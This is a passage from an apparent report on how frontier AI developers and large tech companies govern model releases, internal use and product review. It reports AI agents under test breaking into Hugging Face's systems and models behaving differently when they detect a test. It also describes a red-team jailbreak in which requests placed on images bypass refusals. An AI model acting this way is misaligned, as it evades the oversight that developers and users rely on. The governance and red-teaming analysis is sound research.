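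The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced this guidance on 17 April 2026. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announces the change to bank executives, and *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, lists the earlier documents that the regulators withdrew.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) still calls for effective challenge by people with expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to bring about change. It is looser in other respects. The regulators expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. A bank with an urgent need may use a model before validation is complete if it takes extra care. The regulators also say the quality of validation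 depends on how rigorous the review is "rather than on organizational structure". Internal audit, where a bank involves it, checks whether this process works and generally doesn't repeat the validation.

The new guidance leaves out generative AI and AI agents because the regulators consider them too new and fast-changing, so American banking guidance no longer works as a ready-made rule for frontier developers. The banking precedent does show that a large industry can have people check complicated models they did not build. It is weaker evidence that this separation prevents failures, because the regulators rely on their supervisory experience, which is less convincing than a comparison between banks that did and did not separate building from checking.

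The remark about organisational structure counts against the idea that a new reporting line will fix a weak review. It is partly consistent with the regulators' 2011 position that separate reporting lines may support independence, but that people should judge independence "by actions and outcomes".

### Ethics boards and outside compliance reviews

Some companies may prefer an ethics board to an internal audit function, or want both. Schuett and colleagues divide the design of a board into its responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making, and resources. The board could advise the directors, review releases, interpret the company's principles, or take complaints from whistleblowers.

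The board's legal structure largely determines how independent it can be. An external board is a separate organisation whose contract with the company can make its decisions binding. The company can still ignore a decision and face a claim for breach of contract. An internal board can get information more easily, but its decisions are very hard to make binding, and senior managers can close it down.

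In 2023, Meta's Oversight Board was the only board the team knew of whose decisions could bind a company, and it ruled on posts on Facebook and Instagram, not on the release of AI models. Its budget was $20 million a year, which Meta paid into a trust several years in advance. Paying in advance makes it harder to cut the budget after an unwelcome ruling. By contrast, Axon's former board held two official meetings a year. A board that meets so rarely would struggle to examine each release of a fast-changing product.

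Procedural rules also matter, because an ethics board may be unable to act in an emergency if too many members must be present for a vote or only the company can call an extra meeting. Schuett and colleagues see ethics boards as an additional safety net that largely supports or repeats the work of others.

An outside reviewer could take on a narrower job. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, propose that independent reviewers check whether a developer keeps the promises in its own framework. The reviewers would not ask whether those promises are good enough. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had already committed to such reviews. Homewood and colleagues describe versions of increasing ambition, and the least and most demanding are far apart:

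| | Minimalist | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | One of the Big Four accounting firms | A Big Four firm with technical specialists |
| Evidence | Charts, minutes and public documents | Also procedures, interviews and technical records |
| Method | Grade the promises as written | Turn each promise into specific controls and check those |
| Published | That a review took place | A summary report, with more detail for selected readers |
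| If the company has broken a promise | Delay nothing | Delay certain work until key areas comply |
| Timing | When the company likes | Every 12 months |

Outsiders would learn almost nothing from the minimalist version, since a company could choose a convenient moment, show the reviewer its policies and change nothing. The comprehensive version has real consequences, but it still happens only once a year. Homewood and colleagues also consider reviews tied to events such as a planned release. Staff tend to follow the rules more closely when they expect a reviewer, so a review before release would encourage compliance when the risk is greatest. Companies are likely to resist because the review could delay the launch.

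Finding a suitable reviewer is difficult. Accounting firms know how to check compliance but have little experience of frontier AI. Specialist testers such as METR know frontier AI but have little experience of checking compliance, so Homewood and colleagues suggest pairing them with accounting firms. Reviewers may also be lenient with a large client they want to keep. Some promises are so vague that almost any behaviour would satisfy them, so a developer may need to rewrite its framework before anyone can usefully check it.

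### Do independent auditors know enough to matter?

The main objection to all these proposals is that an independent auditor knows less than the builders and has less influence over the product. A researcher who has spent a year training a model knows which results looked odd, and an engineer on the team can fix a fault the same day. Schuett acknowledges that internal auditors in other industries are often criticized for stepping in too late and sometimes side with the managers they should be watching.

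Proponents of independent auditors have good answers to the question of how auditors would learn enough about a system. Internal auditors keep the access that Raji and colleagues valued in employees. Outside auditors usually see a company at one moment, so Schuett wants them in addition to internal audit. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and OCC considered developers an important source of information, but not a sufficient one. They let developers do part of the validation, provided that someone independent then reviewed that work critically and did additional checks.

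Homewood and colleagues cite research suggesting that employees may tell an outside reviewer about problems they have kept from senior management. Other employees will keep quiet because they fear retaliation or expect nothing to change, so private interviews and whistleblower protection would matter a lot.

The answer on influence is weaker. Schuett replies that internal audit has a direct line to the board, which can replace the chief executive or block a deal. But the auditor depends on the directors to use that power, and a direct line gives the auditor little influence if they care mostly about profit. Directors who do act may also lose, as happened at OpenAI in 2023, when Altman returned and some of the directors who had tried to remove him had to resign.

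Schuett thinks that when auditors arrive late or side with management, the cause is a bad setup and the wrong people, not a flaw in internal audit itself. That may be right, but it makes the proposal hard to test, because anyone can blame a failure on how a company carried it out. Experiments on reporting lines can help a little. In 2011, American bank regulators suggested a more direct test, looking for cases where a bank changed a model or stopped using it in some way because of what the validators found. A frontier developer could keep the same kind of record for its releases.

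## Who decides at frontier developers, according to their own rules

OpenAI and Anthropic both leave the decision to release a model to senior executives and give directors and outsiders smaller roles in it. Each company's safety framework sets out who advises, who approves and what the board may do. The companies wrote these rules themselves and can rewrite them. The rules cover only formal powers, not how often anyone uses them.

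These rules also cover only the worst outcomes. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers catastrophes such as threats to human existence. The hypothetical hiring assistant described earlier would fall far below both thresholds, so neither set of rules would determine who could delay it.

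### How OpenAI decides on a release

Before OpenAI launches a new commercial model, staff run automated tests of how far it could help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI research. They put the results in a Capabilities Report. The company does not name the teams that run the tests or write the report, so outsiders can't tell from the framework whether those teams answer to the managers who built the model.

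The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across OpenAI. The group judges whether the model has crossed either of two danger thresholds, High and Critical. For example, a High model could help a beginner make a known biological weapon, while a Critical one could help an expert create a dangerous new one. If the automated tests leave doubt, the group can ask for more evidence, such as red teaming by human experts or laboratory studies by outsiders.

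For a model above a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report, which lists how the harm could occur and the evidence that the safeguards would prevent it. The advisory group can then recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards too weak and suggest better ones. OpenAI wants these recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains. Under OpenAI's rules, leadership can decide without the advisory group, and the group cannot "filibuster", meaning hold up a launch by withholding its advice. Leadership also appoints the members for one-year terms and picks the chair, who makes the final decisions within the group. OpenAI says the short terms are meant to bring in fresh perspectives while keeping some experienced members. They also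 mean that a member who keeps objecting needs the chief executive's approval to stay for a second year.

The group does have some power of its own. It approves the company's threat models, which describe how an AI system could lead to severe harm. It also decides whether the framework applies to a model when that is unclear. This could matter more than it seems, because the group never reviews models outside the framework.

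The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports from leadership, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course of action. But the company can launch a model without waiting for either of them, and it could not recall published weights if the board later reversed the decision.

One rule formally limits the chief executive, who may not release a High model without safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. But the chief executive also decides whether the safeguards meet that standard, so the rule's effect depends on how seriously they take it.

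### What the Frontier Governance Framework adds

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it complies with California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. It covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It also covers harmful manipulation, such as election interference. OpenAI (2026) still describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach.

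The new document assigns responsibility mostly to legal entities. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with the California law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for complying with the European code. The Irish company's directors oversee the risks for European purposes, though OpenAI describes no procedure for them to stop a launch. The details of who approves a release are in the Preparedness Framework instead.

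OpenAI also promises to assess the new framework at least once every 12 months, but doesn't commit to using an outside assessor. If the assessors find that the company has not followed the European code, it will write and carry out a plan to fix the problem. OpenAI's legal department oversees updates to the framework and considers the factors on which the assessment is based, such as new laws, new model abilities and incidents elsewhere in the industry. The Safety and Security Committee and the Irish board oversee material changes.

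The advisory group, the general counsel and the head of preparedness are among those who may propose changes. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI disbanded the head of preparedness's team in July 2026, but the company disputes the report (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The framework has no rule that protects any of these posts.

### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's first Critical model, GPT-6 Astra, tested these rules. On 7 August 2026, while Astra was still in development, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in the model. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was Critical and judged the safeguards good enough for release. It released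 the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

OpenAI had also paused some training, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training that uses rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. These decisions delayed training, but they can't be credited to the framework alone. They also followed an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

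OpenAI used "we" in its four announcements about Astra between 7 August and 3 September, without mentioning the Safety Advisory Group or identifying who decided. A reader can't tell whether the group recommended the launch, whether the chief executive followed its advice, or whether the board committee looked at the decision beforehand. OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary.

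The case also exposed a gap in the written rules. In 2025 OpenAI promised to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Its example safeguards and security measures were for High models, and it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI still described a revision as future work. It published goals for Critical safeguards on 1 September, in the same announcement in which it judged Astra fit for release.

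Whether OpenAI kept to the halting rule depends on what it had specified internally and when. A halt could reasonably allow small experiments needed to test the safeguards. But if a company writes the standard and judges the model against it within a few weeks, outsiders have little chance to object to the standard before the company applies it.

### How Anthropic decides

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026. It centres on a Risk Report, in which the company explains what its models could do, how well its safeguards work and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Company experts assess the risks and draft the report. Other employees look for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments.

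The report then goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy. Together they decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. The officer also approves relevant decisions about individual models, reviews major contracts, checks that the work has enough resources and settles questions of interpretation.

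Anthropic's policy is closer to a gate than OpenAI's arrangement, because nothing in it lets the chief executive go ahead if the officer refuses to approve. But the policy also has no procedure for a disagreement between the two, and no rules on who appoints the officer, sets their pay or may dismiss them. The officer could also run a research department at the same time. A chief executive who can replace the officer may have little need for a formal right to overrule them.

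After approving a report, the two executives send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of Anthropic's directors. Normally this is only a notification, but the board and the trust must also approve the report if a marginal-risk argument plays a major role in the decision to go ahead.

A marginal-risk argument is, roughly, that a dangerous model adds little danger when similar models already exist. Anthropic frames its version as a collective action problem. If one careful developer pauses while the others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one may lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic rewrote its policy around this idea in February 2026. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it will not commit to following the industry-wide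 recommendations alone.

The argument may sometimes be right, but it is very convenient for a company that wants to launch, so it makes sense to require more approvers when a report relies on it heavily. However, the policy doesn't name who judges whether the argument has played a "major" role, and the executives who approve the report would probably make that judgement first. Anthropic handles redactions more carefully. A report is classified as significantly redacted if any one of the chief executive, the officer, the board or the trust thinks its public version leaves out too much.

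OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it can confirm that another developer has released a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. It must then announce the change, stay more protective than the other developer and find that overall risk would not meaningfully rise. These conditions are stricter than Anthropic's, but OpenAI does not require additional board approval.

| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic |
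|---|---|---|
| Testing | Staff, with outsiders for some deeper tests | Staff, with outsiders where appropriate |
| Report | Capabilities Report, plus a Safeguards Report above a threshold | Risk Report, plus separate analyses of some models |
| Review | Safety Advisory Group | Other employees and usually trusted outsiders |
| Decision | Chief executive or a person they designate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, plus the board and trust if marginal risk plays a major role |
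| Reversal | The board may reverse the decision | The policy gives no one an explicit power to reverse it |

The last row may make the companies look more different than they are, because a board can usually overrule or replace a chief executive whether or not a safety policy mentions it. Writing that power into the policy mostly makes it easier for a director to raise the question.

### Outside reviewers, complaints and changes to the rules

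In April 2026, the trust gained the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers, according to a version history from Anthropic (2026). Without such a request, Anthropic has to commission a full review only if the report covers a model that can automate AI research to the degree the policy describes and the public version omits information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk.

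Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to anyone there. They see a nearly complete report and may publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. Publicity gives them some influence, but they can't block a launch.

Outside reviewers may also comment too late to affect the decision. The chief executive and the officer approve the report before it goes to the board and the trust. Anthropic then sends it to the reviewers within a week and asks for public comments within 30 days. Anthropic calls outside review an experiment and wants to move towards finishing it before the board and trust look at the report. The review would still follow the executives' approval unless Anthropic also changed the order of the other steps.

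Anthropic also pays an outside organisation about once a year to check whether the company has followed its main procedures. This resembles the compliance reviews that Homewood and colleagues proposed. The reviewers don't judge whether the procedures led to good decisions, so Anthropic could pass even if it made bad ones.

In its own check in 2024, Anthropic found that it had finished one set of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and that some tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. It began tracking the missing techniques and extended the interval between tests to six months. Anthropic argued that the shorter deadline led to rushed, poorer testing, which is plausible. But a company that breaks its own rule can always fix the problem by relaxing the rule, so it matters who has to agree to a change.

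At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the company's policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. At OpenAI, changes to the Preparedness Framework go through the same process as other decisions, in which the advisory group makes a recommendation and leadership decides. Even with board approval required, Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. The latest version no longer requires Anthropic to show the complete Risk Report to all staff with regular clearance. At least 200 employees must see the full report, and the others get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic said some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company.

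Employees may notice a broken promise before any director does. Anthropic lets them report one anonymously, either to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who does not work under the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, a board member must be among the recipients. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, including unfounded ones. Schuett would have given the job of receiving reports to internal audit, which has no part in approving releases. The alternative recipients are important at Anthropic because the officer can receive complaints about a process that the officer runs.

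OpenAI also lets any employee raise concerns, and promises to investigate them and correct confirmed violations. Its Preparedness Framework doesn't include a regular report to the board about them.

### Reviews before a launch and reviews by the calendar

OpenAI ties its reviews mainly to what it calls "covered deployments". These include every frontier model it plans to release, major changes to an existing model (such as publishing its weights), and small updates that bring unexpectedly large gains. This lets reviewers examine the specific system that is about to launch while the company can still delay it, but they have to work while colleagues are waiting for an answer.

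A model already on sale gets less regular attention. OpenAI will review the model's safeguards again if it finds reasonable evidence that they aren't working. Under the newer framework, OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the report on its most capable models. It can skip the update if a model's abilities have not materially changed, the model counts as similarly safe or safer, or a more capable one is due in less than a month. A company that releases models often could use the last exemption much of the time.

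Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, whether or not it is about to release anything. Each report covers all the company's public models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. This lets reviewers consider several models together and spot any safeguards the company has weakened since the last report, which a review of a single launch could easily miss.

Anthropic may release several models between two scheduled reports, so it publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than any model whose relevant risks it has already analysed publicly. Anthropic itself decides what counts as "significantly" more capable.

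Several small improvements could add up to a large one without prompting an overall risk assessment. Suppose Anthropic published a Risk Report in March and then released a slightly better model each month from April to August. If it analysed the risks of each one in a system card, the document it publishes with a new model, it would compare each model only with the previous month's. The August model might be far more capable than the March one without any single step being significant. The system cards would still contain test results, and the Responsible Scaling Officer would still have to approve the relevant releases, but the company might not write an overall assessment for the board and the trust until September.

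The two methods would work well together, because a review before launch can stop a particular model and a periodic review can catch slow changes that launch reviews are not designed to detect. Each company does a little of both, but OpenAI's regular reviews have generous exemptions, and Anthropic's reviews between reports depend on its own judgement of how much a model has improved.

### Models used only inside the company

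Before its public launch, a model may already write the company's code or run its experiments, with access to systems that customers cannot reach. The break-in at Hugging Face, for example, happened during a test.

OpenAI applies its Preparedness Framework to agents used only inside the company if they are a substantial advance in capability. Critical models need safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release them. A model with High hacking abilities needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use, while one with a High ability to speed up AI research needs only stronger security. The newer framework covers internal use "in some cases", for the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

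OpenAI tightened its monitoring in August 2026. Until then it had mainly monitored internal coding agents and the training runs it considered riskiest, and not every training run or test in which a model used tools. Under the new system, the most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

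OpenAI expects three teams to stop a training run if they can't agree on what an alert means, apparently without asking anyone more senior. This reverses the usual default, which applies before a launch, when the advisory group has to persuade the chief executive to wait. However, OpenAI didn't make the pause automatic, and the research team still has a strong interest in continuing.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentions another new check, an evaluation of Astra's behaviour that could block the model's use inside the company, but doesn't name who decides whether a model has passed. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was still working on a framework to make this a rule. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* was describing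 different safeguards for research, internal use and public release.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from the same month, announces a pilot with four outside organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They work on site in a secure environment and assess the behaviour of OpenAI's models, its safeguards and its monitoring. The protocols cover talks with employees, conflicts of interest and disputes. If the pilot works well, it could give assessors an employee's access and an outsider's freedom to publish, though OpenAI still hosts them and chose to let them in.

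Anthropic's rules cover an internal model if it poses significantly greater risks than earlier models, either from sabotage by a model that does not share its developers' aims or from the automation of research. The rules always cover a model that Anthropic is deploying for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model poses such risks.

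The deadline runs from that determination, which may come after engineers begin to use the model. If they started on 1 February and the company reached its conclusion on 20 February, the analysis would be due by 22 March, seven weeks after the first use. The next Risk Report must also discuss whether past decisions to use such models still seem reasonable. This gives the executives a reason to keep good records, but the review still comes after what is effectively a release, with the company's own staff and systems as the first users.

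### How twelve frameworks score on oversight

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI also have safety frameworks. Google DeepMind published the third version of its framework in September 2025, and Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) say it covers more kinds of risk and refines how the company assesses them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists internal and external oversight and conditions for halting development among the features that such policies share. METR also notes that each policy takes its own approach, so policies that share a feature can still differ greatly in who holds power.

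The most detailed comparison is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, from December 2025. Researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, scored the frameworks of twelve developers on 65 weighted criteria and published a quotation and their reasoning for each score. The criteria adapt practices from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance.

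Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. For governance alone, it would score 75%, against a median of 20%.

| What the study scored | Result |
|---|---|
| A dedicated executive risk officer | Median 0%. Anthropic scored 75%, while Cohere, G42 and Microsoft scored 25% each |
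| Involvement of internal audit | Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% |
| Governance as a whole | Median 20% |

Four companies got credit for having a risk officer, but OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI did not. The gap between the median and the best practice was larger for governance than for any other area. The researchers suggest that this may be because governance can borrow from other industries, while methods for analysing the risks of frontier AI are still new. If they are right, the missing posts are more a matter of choice than of technical difficulty, since a developer can appoint a risk officer more easily than it can invent a reliable test for a dangerous ability.

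Siméon Campos helped write both the study and the earlier proposal that it took its standard from, so SaferAI was partly measuring how closely companies agreed with its own ideas. The researchers acknowledge that the scoring is partly subjective, and that they assessed whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. Anthropic's 75% therefore reflects a well-documented post and doesn't show whether the officer could withstand pressure from the chief executive. The study also came out before Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026 and OpenAI's second framework, so some scores would probably differ now.

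A company with a low score may still have a risk officer or auditors but leave them out of its framework, as Alphabet does with its internal audit function. A high score can also mislead, because a company can describe a committee that rarely meets. These doubts apply less to the study's finding about wording. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development, and often left it unclear who had the final decision or a veto.

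New laws could make the wording of developers' frameworks better or worse. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that what counts as a violation remains unclear. The threat of a fine gives executives a reason to keep their promises, but also gives their lawyers a reason to promise less. At OpenAI, the legal department oversees updates to the framework written to satisfy the California law.

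## Review offices and red teams at large product companies

The safety frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic deal with catastrophes, so they have little bearing on a tool that drafts medical reports or an assistant that sends email. Companies with many such products need another way to review them, and a central office can't study every launch closely. From July 2025 to June 2026, teams at Microsoft submitted nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features for review before release, or about ten every working day, according to the company's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). Microsoft trains people inside each division to do most of the review work and sends the riskiest cases to specialists. Meta has gone further and lets software make many routine decisions.

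### How Microsoft divides the work

Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI writes the company's internal AI rules, the Responsible AI Standard, and oversees the review of high-risk cases. Natasha Crampton, the chief responsible AI officer, leads the office. A chart in Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* puts the office below executive leadership, which is below the board. In its account of this structure, Microsoft doesn't name Crampton's manager or say who sets the office's budget.

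Most of the people who apply the rules work elsewhere in Microsoft. Each large division has a corporate vice president who is accountable for its compliance and a division lead who runs the process. Employees called champions help product teams prepare for review. The vice presidents sit on a Responsible AI Council, which meets every quarter under Brad Smith, the company's president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer. A board committee on environmental, social and public policy gets regular updates.

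This arrangement makes it hard for a division to leave responsible AI to others. But the vice presidents come from engineering, sales and other business areas, so some of them are probably also responsible for launch dates or revenue. A champion who finds a serious problem may also work for the group that wants to ship the product. That person can go to the central office instead. Microsoft also recently updated its whistleblower process to cover concerns about AI.

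A Microsoft product team first answers a short set of factual questions, and software assigns a risk level and a matching list of requirements. Before release, the team reviews how it has handled the risks with experts from the central office and the divisions, who can add recommendations or requirements. Microsoft received more than 1,300 such cases in 2024, and the yearly volume has since nearly doubled to 2,500. It describes the 2,500 both as reviews it conducted and as cases "submitted to receive guidance", so it is hard to know how much attention a typical case received.

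Some cases go to a specialist team for what Microsoft calls Sensitive Uses. A product qualifies if someone could foreseeably use or misuse it in a way that:

- affects a person's legal status or life opportunities, such as access to healthcare
- causes serious physical or psychological injury
- restricts human rights, for example through cameras that discourage people from protesting.

The specialists include engineers, lawyers and social scientists, and the requirements they set often go beyond the general rules. They handled more than 450 cases in the year to June 2026, bringing the total since 2019 to about 1,900. More than 30% of the recent cases involved AI agents, and nearly 30% involved systems built for particular customers.

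The office can also rule out some uses in advance. In its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* submission, Microsoft distinguishes sensitive uses, which teams must report to the office, from restricted uses, which the office limits by rule. Teams can't deploy another company's AI application for a restricted use.

For everything else, it is less clear whether the office can stop a launch. Its specialists issue requirements, which sounds stronger than giving advice. But Microsoft doesn't explain in its accounts of the release process what happens if a vice president refuses to meet a requirement, or name anyone who could then block the launch.

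### One product from review to release

Smart Impression is a feature that uses a language model to draft a radiologist's impression, the short summary that follows the written findings from a scan. Other doctors use this summary to decide on treatment. The feature qualified for a Sensitive Uses review because a mistake could affect a patient's care.

The reviewers and the product team identified several risks, including summaries that didn't match the findings. Before each release, the product team measured how often this happened, with automated tests and with help from practising radiologists. They looked for errors such as a summary that mentioned a finding absent from the report or omitted a problem's location in the body.

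To meet the specialists' requirements, the team left the feature off by default. A radiologist has to ask for a draft and approve it before it can enter the patient's record. The team also added a way to report errors and wrote a guide to the tool's limits.

Microsoft first gave the feature to more than 100 radiologists, who used it on 40,000 reports. The team interviewed some of them, visited three sites, and improved the model before a wider trial. By the end of that trial, radiologists were accepting half of the drafts unchanged and almost three quarters with at most minor edits. Microsoft then released the feature across the United States.

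The review seems to have shaped the product, and it began early enough for the team to build in the approval step. The acceptance figures are weaker evidence that the drafts were safe, because a tired radiologist might approve a wrong summary that reads well, and this would count as a success. Microsoft's reviewers know about this problem, since they often look at ways to stop people relying too much on medical AI. A better test would have independent radiologists check a sample of the accepted drafts against the scans.

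Copilot Cowork, a more recent Microsoft agent that can send emails and arrange meetings, also went through a Sensitive Uses review. The agent asks for the user's approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the original instructions already gave permission. Microsoft released it to a limited group in late March 2026 and made it generally available in June.

Some problems emerge only after release. Outside researchers found that attackers could use Copilot to open files without leaving a trace in the standard audit log, a flaw that earlier checks had missed. Microsoft searched more than 90 million security records, found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, and fixed it. The search was possible because a second logging system had already recorded the activity.

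### What the red team learned from 100 products

Microsoft's AI Red Team, founded in 2018, works independently of the product teams. It attacks the systems that Microsoft considers riskiest or most novel, usually before release. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's experience from more than 80 operations between 2021 and October 2024.

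The team carried out 67 operations in 2024 and more than 100 in 2025. Far more products and features come up for review, so the central team can't fully attack most of them. Product teams do their own red teaming with tools and guidance from the specialists.

The central team sometimes joins well before launch. For Microsoft's small Phi models, it attacked a candidate version, and the developers used the results to create new training data and retrain the model. They repeated this for several rounds, after which the Phi-3 models produced 75% less harmful content on average. For the voice version of Copilot, internal and external red teams attacked both the underlying model and the finished application, with and without its safeguards.

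In each operation, the testers start with a possible harm and work backwards to the ways someone might cause it. They consider what the system can do and where people will use it. A small model may not understand instructions encoded in base64, so there is little point in attacking it that way. A model deserves more scrutiny when it summarises patient records than when it helps someone write a story.

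Simple attacks often worked as well as sophisticated ones. One model that could read images usually refused written requests for help with illegal activity, but often complied when testers put the same kind of request on top of a picture. In another operation, the testers connected a language model to speech software to build an automated telephone scammer. They also asked an image generator for pictures of bosses and secretaries without mentioning gender, and labelled 50 results for each prompt to look for stereotypes.

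Some of the flaws had little to do with AI. A video-processing product used an outdated component that could let an attacker into internal systems through a specially made file. A tester who looked only at the AI model would have missed this flaw. The product team updated the component and isolated it from the network.

The red team built a program called PyRIT to generate variations of an attack, run them at scale and score the responses. Bullwinkel and colleagues think such tools help testers cover more ground, but that people are still needed to decide which risks matter and to recognise new kinds of harm. Judging whether a response about medicine or chemical weapons is dangerous takes an expert, and someone who knows the local culture may notice an insult that a program misses. The testers also posed as users in distress and had to judge how a vulnerable person might feel about the replies.

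Later research at Microsoft gives more reason to be cautious about automated scores. The researchers found that common red-team measurements, and using one AI model to judge another, can lead to unreliable conclusions about safety. They also found that some models behave differently when they detect a test. This is also a problem for human testers if the model can tell what they are doing.

Microsoft has since started an alliance with 18 universities on six continents to add regional and specialist knowledge. This should help with languages and cultures its own staff know less well.

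By design, the red team only identifies problems, and the product teams are responsible for fixing them. Bullwinkel and colleagues present five case studies but don't report how many flaws they found in total or how many the product teams fixed before launch. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and Sinha (2024) warn that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater". Microsoft's testers avoid this mistake, since they think securing an AI system is never finished. But a product manager could still use a completed red-team operation to reassure customers who can't see the results.

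The fix also has to suit the way people will use the product. Testers found that a Phi-4 model inferred sensitive details, such as personality or country of origin, from a speaker's voice in 27% of test prompts. An instruction not to do this cut the rate to 0.4%, but Phi models are open, so a developer who downloads one can leave the instruction out.

### Review bodies at Google, IBM and Salesforce

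Google set up a review process after publishing its AI principles in 2018. That December Kent Walker, its head of global affairs, described three levels of review. A responsible innovation team made the first assessment, senior experts from across the company gave advice, and a council of senior executives decided the hardest cases. Management therefore had the final say, but the council could hold a product back. Google had completed more than 100 reviews by then, and Walker said the company had decided not to offer a general-purpose facial recognition service until it had worked through the technical and policy questions.

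IBM relies on a board with members from across the company. In 2023 its leaders were Christina Montgomery, the chief privacy and trust officer, and Francesca Rossi, a senior AI researcher. Trained staff in each business unit handled simpler cases and passed difficult ones to the board. The board had a role in decisions as well as advice, so it could presumably turn a project down. Because its leadership is mixed, no single product group controls the board, but its members are IBM employees.

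Salesforce gave the job to a dedicated executive, Paula Goldman, who became its first chief ethical and humane use officer in 2019. Her office also works on rules for what customers may do with Salesforce's products. These rules matter because Salesforce sells software to other businesses, and a product that passes review can still cause harm when a customer uses it. It isn't clear from Goldman's title whether she could stop a launch if a product head objected.

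Like Microsoft, all three companies sent harder questions to a small group of senior reviewers. These reviewers would seldom see a case that looked routine, so the people doing the first assessment had a lot of influence.

### How Meta automated its risk review

Meta used to require human assessors to approve updates to Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp before they could reach billions of users. The assessors considered whether an update might violate people's privacy, harm children or spread false information. Privacy reviews had been compulsory since a 2012 agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, according to current and former employees.

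In May 2025 NPR, the American public radio network, cited internal documents showing that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these assessments (Allyn and Bond, 2025, *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*). Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an "instant decision" that lists the risks and what to do about them. Once the team confirms that it has met the requirements, it can launch. Humans review a project if it involves new risks or the team asks for more feedback, but no longer by default.

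Michel Protti, then Meta's chief privacy officer for product, told staff that the changes would simplify decisions and give product teams more responsibility. The documents also showed that Meta was considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Decisions about products and data in the European Union would stay with Meta's headquarters in Ireland.

Several insiders objected to the change. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, pointed out that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that Meta doesn't evaluate them mainly on privacy. Allyn and Bond add that Meta judges product teams partly on how fast they launch. Krieger said some earlier self-assessments had become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks. An employee close to the reviews called the change "fairly irresponsible". A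 former employee thought it was self-defeating, because outsiders who scrutinized Meta's launches regularly found problems the company should have taken more seriously.

Some people saw benefits in automation. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, thought it could reduce duplicated work as long as people kept checking the systems. Krieger also thought Meta could streamline the reviews but expected their quality to fall if it went too far.

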